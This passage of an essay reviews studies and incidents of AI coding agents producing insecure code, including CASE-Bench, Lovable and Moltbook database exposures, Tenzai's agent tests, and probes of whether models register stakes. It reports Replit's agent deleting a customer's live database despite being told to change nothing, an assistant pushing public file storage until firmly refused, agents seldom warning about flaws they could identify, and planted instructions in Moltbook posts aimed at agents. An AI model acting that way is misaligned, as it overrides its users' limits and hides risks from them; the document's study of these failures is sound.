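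But a project's files often contain evidence of its safeguards. *Reparo* (2026) describes a system in which language models reconstruct a project's access rules from its code, comments and documentation, without seeing the rules themselves. Its developers tested it on 228 GitHub projects. In their case studies, when a project contained enough evidence, the system recovered the main rules and sometimes corrected mistakes in the project's own version. All 228 projects use a special language for writing access rules, so they probably document permissions better than most.

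### What agents read before they write

A coding agent can search the project, so it doesn't depend on someone else's choice of files. Yu and colleagues ran two agents, SWE-agent and Claude Code, on all 145 tasks. The agents could read and run the whole project but edit only the gap, with a limit of 50 steps and two dollars per task.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Runs that saw the safeguard | Runs that saw an insecure example |
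|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 16.6% | 29% | 46% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 16.1% | 27% | 43% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 18.4% | 36% | 51% |

The last column counts only the 74 tasks whose projects contain an insecure example. The two models wrote almost equally secure code in the same agent program, and the difference between the programs was also too small to conclude much from. The agents wrote working code more often than the same model did with the best fixed selection of files (by 2.7 to 7.1 points), but their code was no more secure.

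The agents had read 16 to 26 times as much of the project as fits into the fixed selections, so the problem was what they searched for. About 71% of their searches named something functional, such as a file format, and only 9% named a security concept. Counting every search with a security purpose, however it was worded, raised this to 13%. An agent can spend most of its effort exploring and still miss the rule. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, cites another group's analysis of logs from OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, in which the agents devoted more of their activity to navigating a project than to writing the patch.

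A project's owners could tell agents about its safeguards in a context file (a file of standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`), but they seldom do. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files and found security instructions in 14.8% and test procedures in 75.9%.

### Missing information and unused information

Seeing the safeguard was associated with better results only when the agent used it. When agents saw and used it, 34.5% of runs produced working, secure code, compared with 15.8% when they saw it but didn't use it and 12.7% when they never saw it. Agents didn't use the safeguard in 41% of the runs where they saw it. If they had seen it in every run, with the same rates of use and success, about 27% of runs would have produced working, secure code (0.59 × 34.5 + 0.41 × 15.8). That is close to the 24.8% that the six models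 reached when the researchers put the marked safeguards in the prompt. The agents' runs weren't a controlled experiment, and tasks with easily found safeguards may be easier in other ways, but both figures suggest that finding the safeguard solves only part of the problem.

A model can therefore fail because it lacks the information or because it doesn't use the information it has. In OpenEMR, a model could not determine the right permission without `demographics.php`. With the safeguards marked, four answers checked the right permission, but only after the program had processed the request. Across all the tasks, failures caused by a missing safeguard fell from 20.6 per 100 answers with the methods designed for function to 12.3 with the methods designed for security. Failures in which the model ignored or misapplied a safeguard in the prompt rose from 10.7 to 21.3.

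Models also sometimes write vulnerable code even though they can identify the flaw when asked. Sun and colleagues asked agents that had written vulnerable C and C++ code whether the code contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific flaw in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents said in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed other code in the project, which had a similar flaw. Explanations given after the fact may not identify the real cause, but these fit the experiment, in which changing that other code changed the result. Few agents volunteered a warning when they finished. Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable answers and GPT-6 Astra for none.

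Better retrieval helps a model that lacks the rule, but a model that has the rule and ignores it needs something like a review after it has written the code. Sun and colleagues suggest such a review, but they asked their question only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so their results don't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm. Telling agents to be careful with existing code reduced the harm from insecure code nearby, but also some of the benefit from secure code.

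The same distinction applies to stakes, but with less evidence. CASE-Bench measures whether a model finds and applies a particular safeguard, which a model could do by copying the nearest permission check without considering what it protects. Renaming the safeguards throughout a project lowered the share of secure answers by 3.1 points, which suggests that models recognise some of them by names such as `check_permission`. The benchmark never changes the stakes while keeping the code the same, so it can't show whether an agent searches harder for safeguards in a medical system than in an image converter. The finished code also can't show whether a model registered the stakes internally and then disregarded them.

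### Old flaws and remembered code

The vulnerabilities in CASE-Bench are public, and some are several years old, so the models may have seen the projects in training. This could affect the results in either direction, because a model might remember the repaired code or the vulnerable code. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failures per model on that team's own benchmark and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw. When Yu and colleagues altered some of their tasks to make memory less useful, the share of secure answers changed by at most 1.6 points. More recent tasks gave similar results, but Yu and colleagues still don't rule out an effect from training.

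Six of the 51 projects supply 67 of the 145 tasks. Without them, Source-sink's advantage drops only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.2 points. Each exploit also tests only one attack. On 40 tasks, the researchers tried variations of the attack on answers that had resisted the original, and 7.3% of those answers failed. The true share of secure code is therefore probably somewhat lower than the tables show.

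## Prototype-grade code in live services

Flawed code harms nobody in a benchmark, but in a published application it can put users at risk. Publishing has become easy. Lovable, a Swedish service for people who can't program, turns a plain-language description into a working website. A prototype that three friends try out can reasonably lack most safeguards. Once strangers sign up, the same code handles their data, and nobody may have asked the model to recheck it.

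Investigators can usually establish which safeguard such an application lacked, but seldom have public prompts to help explain why. The model may have misjudged the stakes, or the prompt may not have included them. A platform's default setting or a hurried user may also have caused the omission.

### Applications built on Lovable

In a traditional web application, the browser sends requests to a server, and code on the server selects which database rows to return. Lovable's applications ran mostly in the browser and sent their queries straight to a database hosted by another company, Supabase. Each query includes a key that identifies the project but not the user, since anyone can read the key in the page's code.

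This puts the trust boundary at the database itself. The condition `AND owner = ?`, which keeps users of a shared to-do app out of each other's tasks, gives no protection in browser code, because a visitor can delete it before sending the query. The database has to apply the condition. PostgreSQL, the database software behind Supabase, does this with row-level security, a set of rules attached to each table. For a table of debts, the rules might be:

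```sql
ALTER TABLE debts ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY read_own ON debts FOR SELECT
  USING (owner = auth.uid());
```

The first command blocks visitors from any row that no policy lets them access. The second lets logged-in users read the rows they own. With neither command, anyone with the public key can retrieve the whole table.

Palmer (2025), who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, describes in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* how he found this flaw on 20 March 2025. He changed one request on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script to check 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. The script opened each homepage, recorded its requests to outside services, and altered them to ask for all the data. It found 303 exposed endpoints (addresses that answer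 such requests) in 170 projects, or 10.3% of those checked. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which let a program use a paid service at the owner's expense.

The 10.3% is not an estimate for all Lovable applications. The script never logged in or went beyond the homepage, so it probably missed some exposures, and showcase projects may be more polished than most. But some tables are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't report how many of the 170 projects leaked personal data. Albergotti (2025) writes in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that all of them did, which goes further than Palmer's account.

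The flaw also let strangers change data. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the site restricted requests from logged-in users, but deleting the login details from a request removed the restriction. He then added a record marked "paid" without paying.

Lovable had confirmed receiving Palmer's first report in March. In April it released a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a table had any policy. A policy ending in `USING (true)`, which lets everyone read everything, would have passed. That month, Albergotti reports, the company also told users that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. After Palmer published his findings, Lovable conceded on X that its security was not yet as good as it wanted.

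Lovable nevertheless disputes the official record of the flaw, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data (NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

The missing or faulty policies are well established, but what caused them is not. In his first email to Lovable, Palmer hypothesized that many users didn't understand row-level security and that Lovable generated the insecure queries anyway. Nobody has published the prompts, so it is unknown whether the model was given any description of the data it would handle. An ownership rule is also a baseline safeguard in any program with user accounts, so the 170 projects are better evidence of too little care in general than of caution that failed to follow the stakes. Palmer could have used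 his scan to test the latter by comparing how often projects exposed payment records with how often they exposed mailing lists.

The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a later failure of a different kind on the same platform. An education app's login check worked backwards, giving anonymous visitors full access and blocking logged-in users. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Either someone had asked for the check or the model had added it unprompted, so the error was in how the safeguard was written rather than in overlooking the need for one.

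### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in January 2026. Its founder said he had not written a line of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site and within minutes found its Supabase key in the page's code. As with the Lovable applications, the key was harmless in itself, but the database behind it had no row-level security.

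The researchers could read about 4.75 million records, including 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and the login tokens of 1.5 million registered agents. Any one of these tokens was enough to take over an account. Some messages contained keys for OpenAI's services, so a breach of Moltbook could have cost its users money elsewhere. The researchers could also edit any post. Since other agents read the posts, an attacker could have planted instructions for thousands of them to follow.

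Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured three tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13. Wiz then found that strangers could still change posts. After Moltbook blocked that, Wiz found three more open tables, one with about 29,000 email addresses. Moltbook made the last repair at 01:00, less than three hours after the report. The safeguard was evidently quick to add, but the team had to remember to add it to every table. A database that denied all access by default would have protected the tables they forgot.

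Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting, but doesn't say whether the model left it off, the founder turned it off, or neither of them considered it. Wiz also says AI tools don't yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf, but this incident can't confirm that general opinion. If the model wrote the table definitions, it had good evidence that the data was private, because they included a column called `api_key` and a table called `agent_messages`. It could not have known how many people would join. The possible harm grew within days as people joined, whatever anyone had told the model at the start.

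Moltbook also had no rate limit on registration, so anyone could create agents in a loop, and its 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. The attention the site drew made this smaller omission matter, because nobody would have had much reason to create agents in bulk in a private trial.

### Five coding agents and the same three applications

In December 2025, Tenzai, a start-up that sells AI-based security testing, ran an experiment in which the prompts are known, unlike in these incidents, because its researchers wrote them. Five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each built the same three web applications. The prompts specified the applications' functions and technologies but gave no security guidance.

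The researchers searched the 15 applications with three static analysers, Tenzai's own hacking agent and Claude Code, and people verified every finding, according to their abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026). They count 70 vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* gives 69. Both figures average nearly five per application.

| Flaw | How often it occurred | What a programmer needs to know to avoid it |
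|---|---|---|
| Exploitable SQL injection | 0 of 15 applications | A standard technique |
| Exploitable cross-site scripting | 0 of 15 applications | A standard technique |
| Orders for a negative quantity | 4 of 5 agents | How a shop works |
| Products with a negative price | 3 of 5 agents | How a shop works |
| Server-side request forgery | 5 of 5 agents | Which addresses the server may contact |

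In server-side request forgery, a user gives the application a web address that only the server can reach, such as a private page on the owner's network, and the application fetches it. Tenzai deliberately included a task that invited this flaw, so the result doesn't show how common the flaw is in ordinary requests.

The researchers attribute the absence of cross-site scripting to the agents' proper use of frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for web software. The agents often failed to clean users' text, but the frameworks kept these flaws from becoming exploitable. This explains why the result differs from Veracode's test, in which only 15% of the relevant tasks had secure code. Veracode's models had to complete a single function, often without a framework.

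Negative orders are a business-logic flaw like the negative refund, and probably a specification failure too. The prompts didn't say that quantities must be positive, and SecurityWeek accepts that one could blame the prompt, but a description of a shop already implies that requirement.

The permission flaws, by contrast, are closer to a capability failure. According to the researchers, the agents enforced simple rules about who may do what, but struggled with more complex ones "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". A blog post summarising Tenzai's findings, xhack-net's *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin. Tenzai's Head-to-Head Test of Five Vibe-Coders*, gives two examples in which an agent wrote a check but missed a way around it. Codex checked who owned an order only for users with the shopper role, so users with any other role could read everyone's orders. Claude Code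 checked ownership before a logged-in user deleted a product, but let visitors who had not logged in delete any product.

The agents also left out protections that no feature depends on. Almost none of the applications limited login attempts, set security headers (instructions that make browsers refuse certain risky actions) or stopped other websites from sending requests in a logged-in user's name. The researchers later reran the prompts with general security instructions, with security requirements that an agent added beforehand, or with a review by the coding agent itself. These methods solved "a lot (but not all)" of the problems, though the abstract gives no figures. The improvement suggests that the agents could write much of what they had omitted.

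Tenzai did not vary the stakes, so the test can't show whether an agent would have been more careful when writing code for a bank. The test also covered too few applications to rank the agents. Ori David, one of the researchers, told Holmes and McLaughlin that there was no real winner (*Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

### Told that the application was going live

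Newer models left similar gaps even when the prompt mentioned live use. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) six successive prompts to build a web application with logins, file uploads and an admin area. The last prompt asked the agent to configure the application "for production deployment". Each agent built it three times in FastAPI and three times in Next.js, for a total of 12 versions.

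None of the 12 put a limit on login attempts or set the security headers that Ong and Vikati tested for, and only three rejected a one-letter password. Both agents also left FastAPI's automatic description of every endpoint public, which would help an attacker plan. So an agent told that an application is about to go live may still leave out the protections that live use requires. The prompt for this step did list other things to set up, such as error messages and request logging, and the agents may have treated that list as complete. The prompt also didn't describe the users or how a breach would affect them.

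Ong and Vikati conclude that the agents mostly did only what the prompt asked. This is slightly too harsh, because all 12 versions prevented path traversal and avoided revealing which email addresses had accounts. However, the prompt's rule for naming uploaded files may have made path traversal easier to prevent.

The experiment's results also depended on the framework. On 25 tests of requirements that the prompts did state, the agents scored 92% to 96% with FastAPI but averaged only 73% to 75% with Next.js. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of this gap to checks that FastAPI supplies automatically. For instance, the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON uploads, but two of Claude Code's three Next.js versions accepted a Windows program. The agents and prompts were the same in both frameworks, so this is better evidence for defaults as a cause than the Lovable and Moltbook incidents are. The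 size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three versions for each combination of agent and framework.

An AI can also recommend an insecure setting. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, describe how their team at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, prepared a colleague's video-making prototype for wider use. The AI suggested making the file storage public, which could have leaked unreleased marketing material. When the team objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a secure alternative only after a firm refusal. It also proposed giving a service account, the identity under which a program runs, far more access than the task needed. The team caught both mistakes in time. They don't report what information the AI had about the files, so it may have misjudged the stakes or lacked the information to judge them. A hurried user,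 or one who knew less about security, might have accepted either suggestion.

### Changes to the defaults

Wiz recommends that AI assistants turn on row-level security whenever they create a Supabase database. If the builder then forgets to write a policy, the page stays empty until someone adds one. Without row-level security, the application would work and the builder wouldn't notice that its data was exposed. The safeguard could still fail if a frustrated user tells the model to make the data appear, because the quickest way to do that is `USING (true)`.

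Lovable has changed a different default, project visibility. Projects on its free plan were once public, and other people could read their source code and the user's conversation with the AI. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), many users thought "public" meant only that visitors could see the finished site. The company removed this access during 2025 and made all new projects private by default that November. In February 2026, a change to Lovable's systems again let any Lovable user with the link read the conversations and code of public projects. Outside researchers reported the problem from 22 February, but the contractor handling the reports closed them because Lovable's instructions still described the access as intended. Lovable fixed the problem on 20 April, within two hours of a public complaint.

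That fault was in the platform, not in code a model had written for a customer, so it is weak evidence about context blindness. Making a project private also doesn't fix the 2025 flaw, because the setting controls who can see the code and conversation, while the published application and its database remain reachable. A more relevant change is that Lovable began offering penetration testing with the security company Aikido in April 2026, according to Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach*. Testers attack an application to find its weaknesses, and they can find a policy that exists but is wrong, if users think their application is important enough to test.

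### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In May 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, commented on Lovable's troubles in Albergotti's article. He argued that a tool that makes publishing easy should also make it hard to expose sensitive data by accident. That July, Replit's agent deleted the live database of a customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no changes without his permission.

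A lack of information can't fully explain the deletion, because the agent had been explicitly told to change nothing. That instruction didn't fully describe the stakes, and Lemkin's posts can't show whether the agent recognized what the data was worth. They do show that a clear statement in the prompt may not control what an agent does many steps later.

The agent could break the rule because it had access to the live data. Jha and colleagues point out that the same agent has little autonomy when a person approves each change and a lot when it runs unattended. Koul and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking an AI to write tests and having the build system reject code that lacks them. An agent can ignore the request, but it can't get code without tests past the check. The equivalent safeguard for Lemkin's database would have been to give the agent an account without permission to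 delete anything.

Masad acknowledged the deletion and said that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent experimenting with the development database can then destroy only test data, even if it has misunderstood the stakes or forgotten its instructions. The separation doesn't prevent flaws in the code the agent writes, so a missing ownership check still goes live with the rest of the application.

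## Do models register that the stakes are high?

A model that leaves the ownership check out of a payment system may not have registered that the program handles other people's money. Or it may have registered this and still written the code it would have written for a to-do app. A clearer description of the software might help in the first case but might change nothing in the second.

Researchers can test whether models register high stakes by checking whether a model's internal processing differs between high-stakes and low-stakes text, or by changing the stakes in a prompt and comparing the answers. Most experiments so far concern conversations and professional advice, not programs.

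### Reading the stakes from a model's activations

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per token at each one. The numbers carry what the model has worked out about the text so far, but people can't read them directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts one piece of information from them. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score:

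score = σ(*w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + … + *wₙaₙ*)

The *a*'s are the activations averaged over all the tokens, the *w*'s are the weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, without changing the language model. If the probe works on new examples, the activations must contain information related to the label.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to separate high-stakes conversations from low-stakes ones. They call an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training texts in pairs. In one pair, a coastal community asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant dumping waste, and a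 teacher asks how to revive pupils' interest in composting. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and texts for which GPT-4o's rating was uncertain, which left about 8,000.

They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these in the same way. A version of the probe that also learned how much weight to give each token had an average AUROC of 0.916. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen high-stakes text above a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was above 0.99 on new texts of the kind GPT-4o had written for training.

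The probe therefore lost some accuracy on unfamiliar material but still did well. Results were similar for a smaller Llama model (0.887) and Google's Gemma-3-27B (0.913). The probe did less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of the low-stakes texts, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

These scores depend on GPT-4o's labels, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's standard for high stakes, which may not match anyone else's. The researchers rated 20 texts from each outside dataset and agreed with GPT-4o about whether a text was high-stakes 87% of the time, and with each other 78% of the time. Removing the texts with middle ratings also made the task easier, and much ordinary software would probably fall in that range. For example, a small hairdresser's booking system holds some personal data but not much.

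A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe had access to more than vocabulary. A single alarming word could still mislead it. It gave a high-stakes score to a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the score dropped to low-stakes.

### Information the model may not use

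McKenzie and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B directly whether each conversation was high-stakes, and its answers had an AUROC of 0.929, slightly above the probe's. The probe used activations from the conversation alone, so its result shows that activations differ between high- and low-stakes conversations even when the model isn't asked about stakes.

A probe may find information that the model never uses in its answer. The activations for a request to build a clinic's records system will almost certainly differ from those for a recipe app, if only because the words differ. A probe could learn to tell the two requests apart even if the model wrote the same database function for both. Finding the information would rule out the idea that the model failed to register the signs of high stakes, but it wouldn't explain why the code doesn't reflect them.

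None of the six outside datasets consists of coding tasks. The training texts covered technology and cybersecurity, and some of the imagined users were developers, but the texts were messages about situations, not requests for programs. The closest dataset was ToolACE, in which a model calls outside tools to complete a task. The probe missed many high-stakes cases there because the stakes depended on where the system was used. For instance, looking up a share price is routine, but it becomes high-stakes when the model supplies live trading information for a financial company.

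The problem is worse in code. The lookup function in a to-do app and the one in a payment system may differ by two words, and everything that makes one of them important is elsewhere in the project. A probe trained on dramatic messages about pollution and surgery could easily fail to detect the difference, so a low score on a coding request would not show that the model had failed to register it.

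### Adding a "high-stakes" direction

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can change the activations and see whether the answer changes with them. This is called activation steering. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, tried it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts through the model and recorded the activations at a middle layer. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, which they then added to the activations while the model wrote an answer:

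*v* = average activation for high stakes − average activation for low stakes

new activation = old activation + *α* × *v*

The number *α* sets the strength of the change, and the researchers tried 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. They report that adding the direction to low-stakes prompts produced more disclaimers and words such as "carefully", while subtracting it from high-stakes prompts made the answers more confident and directive. Larger values of *α* had larger effects.

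The printed examples give much weaker support. One prompt asks whether to go for a 20-minute walk or do some stretching. The model's ordinary answer compares the two. With the direction added, it advises the user to think about long-term financial goals before buying a new laptop, which is cautious but unrelated to the question. The subtraction example is titled "Quitting a Stable Job to Become a Freelance Artist", yet even the unaltered answer tells the user to leave an abusive partner, so the prompt and answer may not belong together. After subtraction, the model writes "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances", which is hardly more confident or directive.

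The laptop answer also suggests that the direction contains more than stakes. The prompts came from a set of questions about breaking up, leaving a job, having children, moving abroad and investing savings. These differ from a question about stretching in subject and emotional tone as well as stakes, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Adding the direction could therefore make a model talk about money and major decisions without making it weigh any harm.

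Cahyono and Subramanian call the experiment preliminary and say that its limits, generality and robustness need more study, especially in other kinds of model and in real use. They give no success rate and no comparison with a random direction of the same size, which might also have changed the model's answers.

A stronger test for code would take the direction from pairs of programming requests that differ only in their stakes. Researchers could add it to the model's activations while the model wrote a fixed set of functions, then count the stakes-dependent safeguards and check that the programs still worked. If the safeguards increased with this direction but not with a random one, that would be good evidence that the model's representation of the stakes can influence its code, though the influence might still be too weak to matter in ordinary use.

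### Advice that changes with the stakes

Models' behaviour is more direct evidence of whether the stakes affect their answers. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and several older Llama and Gemma models, on dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each dilemma concerns honesty, confidentiality or autonomy (a person's right to decide, or a professional's independence). One part of the study used 144 scenarios that varied the stakes, whether the model was the decision-maker or an adviser, and whether the prompt named the profession.

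The researchers took the right answer from professional codes and other official standards. They wrote the low-stakes and high-stakes versions so that the same rule applied to both. For example, a doctor may sometimes break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, but neither version was meant to meet the conditions for doing so. A perfect model would therefore score the same at both levels. A coding model, however, should respond differently when the stakes change, because the safeguards software needs depend on them.

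Each model answered every scenario ten times. Three language models graded the answers without being shown which model had written each one, though all three were also among the models tested. An answer got full marks if it matched the professional rule and half marks if it partly matched. The average score was 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes.

That average combines many small differences with a few very large ones. The score changed by more than 20 percentage points in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value. It was higher at high stakes in 38 of these and lower in five. The table shows some of the largest changes.

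| Rule under test | Model | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: be open with the patient | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8% | 100% |
| Medicine: keep the patient's confidence | Gemma 3 27B | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| National security: protect the institution's information | Average of all 12 | 9.9% | 88.2% |

The two medical results go in opposite directions, but the same tendency could explain both. Several models told the patient about omitted information when the consequences were serious but often kept quiet when they seemed minor, although the duty to be open applied in both cases. In the confidentiality scenarios, ten of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, apparently because they were more willing to reveal private information. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that severity makes models more likely to disclose information, which was the right response to the omissions but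 the wrong one in the confidentiality scenarios.

The national security result does not fit this pattern, and it depends on the grader. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the only grader, scores were nearly equal for high and low stakes, at about 75%, so the researchers treat the result as an illustration rather than a finding. The overall gap was more stable, ranging from 9.2 to 11.3 points across the three graders.

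The medical results also have weaknesses. No doctor or other professional checked the scenarios, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements about when harm is serious enough to justify disclosure. If each situation appeared in all eight combinations of stakes, role and wording, the 144 scenarios came from only 18 separate situations, or one or two for each combination of profession and value. Repeating a scenario ten times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether a different medical dilemma would give the same result.

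Even so, models that gave such different advice at high and low stakes must have been responding to something in the description of the consequences. Naming the profession made only a one-point difference, which suggests that the models could usually recognise a doctor's or a lawyer's situation from the facts. The models noticed context but responded to it unreliably, and some became less careful with a patient's private information when the stakes were high. A similar mismatch may explain DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for politically sensitive clients.

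Asking for more information is another form of caution. In a separate experiment, Cahyono and Subramanian put 100 questions about major life decisions to five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, and counted the questions the models asked. The models asked more as the situations became less clear-cut, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But the clearest cases included physical abuse and armed conflict, where a bad decision could be fatal. The number of questions seems to have depended on how uncertain the right answer was, and the amount of harm at stake may have had little effect.

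### Caution that appears on request

A model can also leave out relevant doubts it could have raised because of how someone phrases a request. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) studied whether models warn that a correlation does not prove a cause. All six scenarios involved companies that had adopted AI. In one, the time staff spent writing reports had fallen by an average of 40%, but other workflow improvements made at the same time could have explained the drop.

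Okumura presented the same facts in two ways. The academic prompt asked the model to examine them logically "from the perspective of causal relationships". The practical prompt asked for advice a manager could use in a meeting. Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered each version of each scenario ten times. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the evidence, such as another possible cause, but not if it only gave a general reminder to be careful.

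| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | Practical prompt, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Okumura followed each practical answer with the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships". The request didn't mention any particular flaw in the evidence, but the models usually found one. They evidently had the knowledge to be cautious but didn't apply it in their first answers.

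Nearly all the cautious practical answers came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. The other five scenarios were requests for a plan or for help presenting a case, and only one of their 200 answers was cautious. Okumura concludes that pressure to be helpful suppresses caution. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since the academic version and the request to reconsider both told the model to think about causes. The models were cautious when a prompt pointed them to the problem and seldom otherwise. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in chip design when they had models write a security analysis before the code.

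The experiment has other limits. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the grades by hand and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were for practical answers from Opus. A cap of 1,000 tokens on most answers may also have cut off some caveats at the end.

Okumura changed the form of the request but not the stakes, so the results can't show whether a model becomes more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. The stakes were arguably higher for the practical question, because a manager was about to act on the answer, yet the response was far less cautious. This suggests that the kind of answer a user asks for can affect caution more than the answer's possible consequences. A request for code resembles the practical question because the user wants something that works and seldom asks the model to raise doubts about it.

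### Warnings inside the code

Still, a model that gives more careful advice about a clinic may not write safer code for one. Adding a caveat takes one sentence, but adding a tamper-evident log takes design work and can introduce new faults. The medical dilemmas also describe what may happen to the patient, while someone who asks for a database function often leaves out the consequences. A model can also express caution in words without changing the program, as when the steered Qwen model added disclaimers and the word "carefully".

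Morkonda and colleagues found examples of this in code from seven older tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini. In at least one case, a model wrote insecure code and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Other programs contained a line like this one:

```python
app.run(debug=True)  # Set debug=False for production
```

The line starts a web application in Flask, a Python framework, with debug mode on. This mode gives programmers a console for inspecting data and running code. On a live website, a stranger may be able to use that console to run code on the server. Debug mode alone accounted for about a quarter of the 995 vulnerabilities in the study.

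These comments are a limited form of security caution. They distinguish a demonstration from a real application, which is a rough distinction between low and high stakes. Since the prompts didn't describe the larger application, a model could have read the request as asking for a demonstration. But the warning only helps if someone reads it and changes the line.

Morkonda and colleagues write that the model was "aware" the code was insecure, and the quotation marks around the word are theirs. The comment in the code shows that the model could produce the relevant warning. But programming tutorials often pair simplified code with similar warnings, so the model may have reproduced both together without assessing the user's situation. The researchers don't report how many programs contained such comments. To find out whether the model writes different code for a real application, they would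 have had to repeat the prompts with a statement that the application was real and check whether the insecure lines disappeared.

A model doesn't need to judge the stakes to handle debug mode safely. Morkonda and colleagues recommend that models turn it off by default and add a comment explaining how to turn it on for testing. A user who overlooks the comment then goes without debug mode instead of running an exposed server. Amazon's CodeWhisperer, one of the seven tools, never turned debug mode on in any of its 81 programs.

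## An experiment in giving the model its security requirements

Models leave out many safeguards that they can write when told to. An organisation could therefore work out an application's security requirements and give them to the model with the task. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested this approach with Claude models on two benchmarks, using requirements from a security manual he wrote himself.

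### From risk level to code

The manual describes a process with four steps:

1. The organisation scores an application on three axes: its exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the impact of a failure.
2. The scores together give a risk level, from L1 (the lowest) to L3. An application security engineer must approve a rating of L2 or L3, and regulations can make some requirements mandatory at any level.
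3. A program called the selector takes the text of the coding task and the risk level. It matches words in the task to ten areas of security, such as input validation, and returns the requirements for those areas at that level.
4. The coding agent reads the requirements and writes the code.

Exposure affects the probability of a breach, and the other two axes affect the harm, so the scores cover most of the expected-loss calculation. A to-do app on one laptop would presumably score low on all three. A clinic's records system on a closed network would have little exposure but very sensitive data. As with the OWASP ASVS, people choose the level, so the model never has to judge the stakes.

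The selector returns labels that don't specify how to implement the requirements. For a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two), it returned 15 requirements, such as "general validation of external input", and eight broader objectives, including "Controlled Failure And Non-Revealing Client Error Surface". The agent responded to that objective by capping the calculation at the 100,000th number. The label doesn't include a limit, so the model had to work out what the objective meant for this function.

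### Two benchmarks

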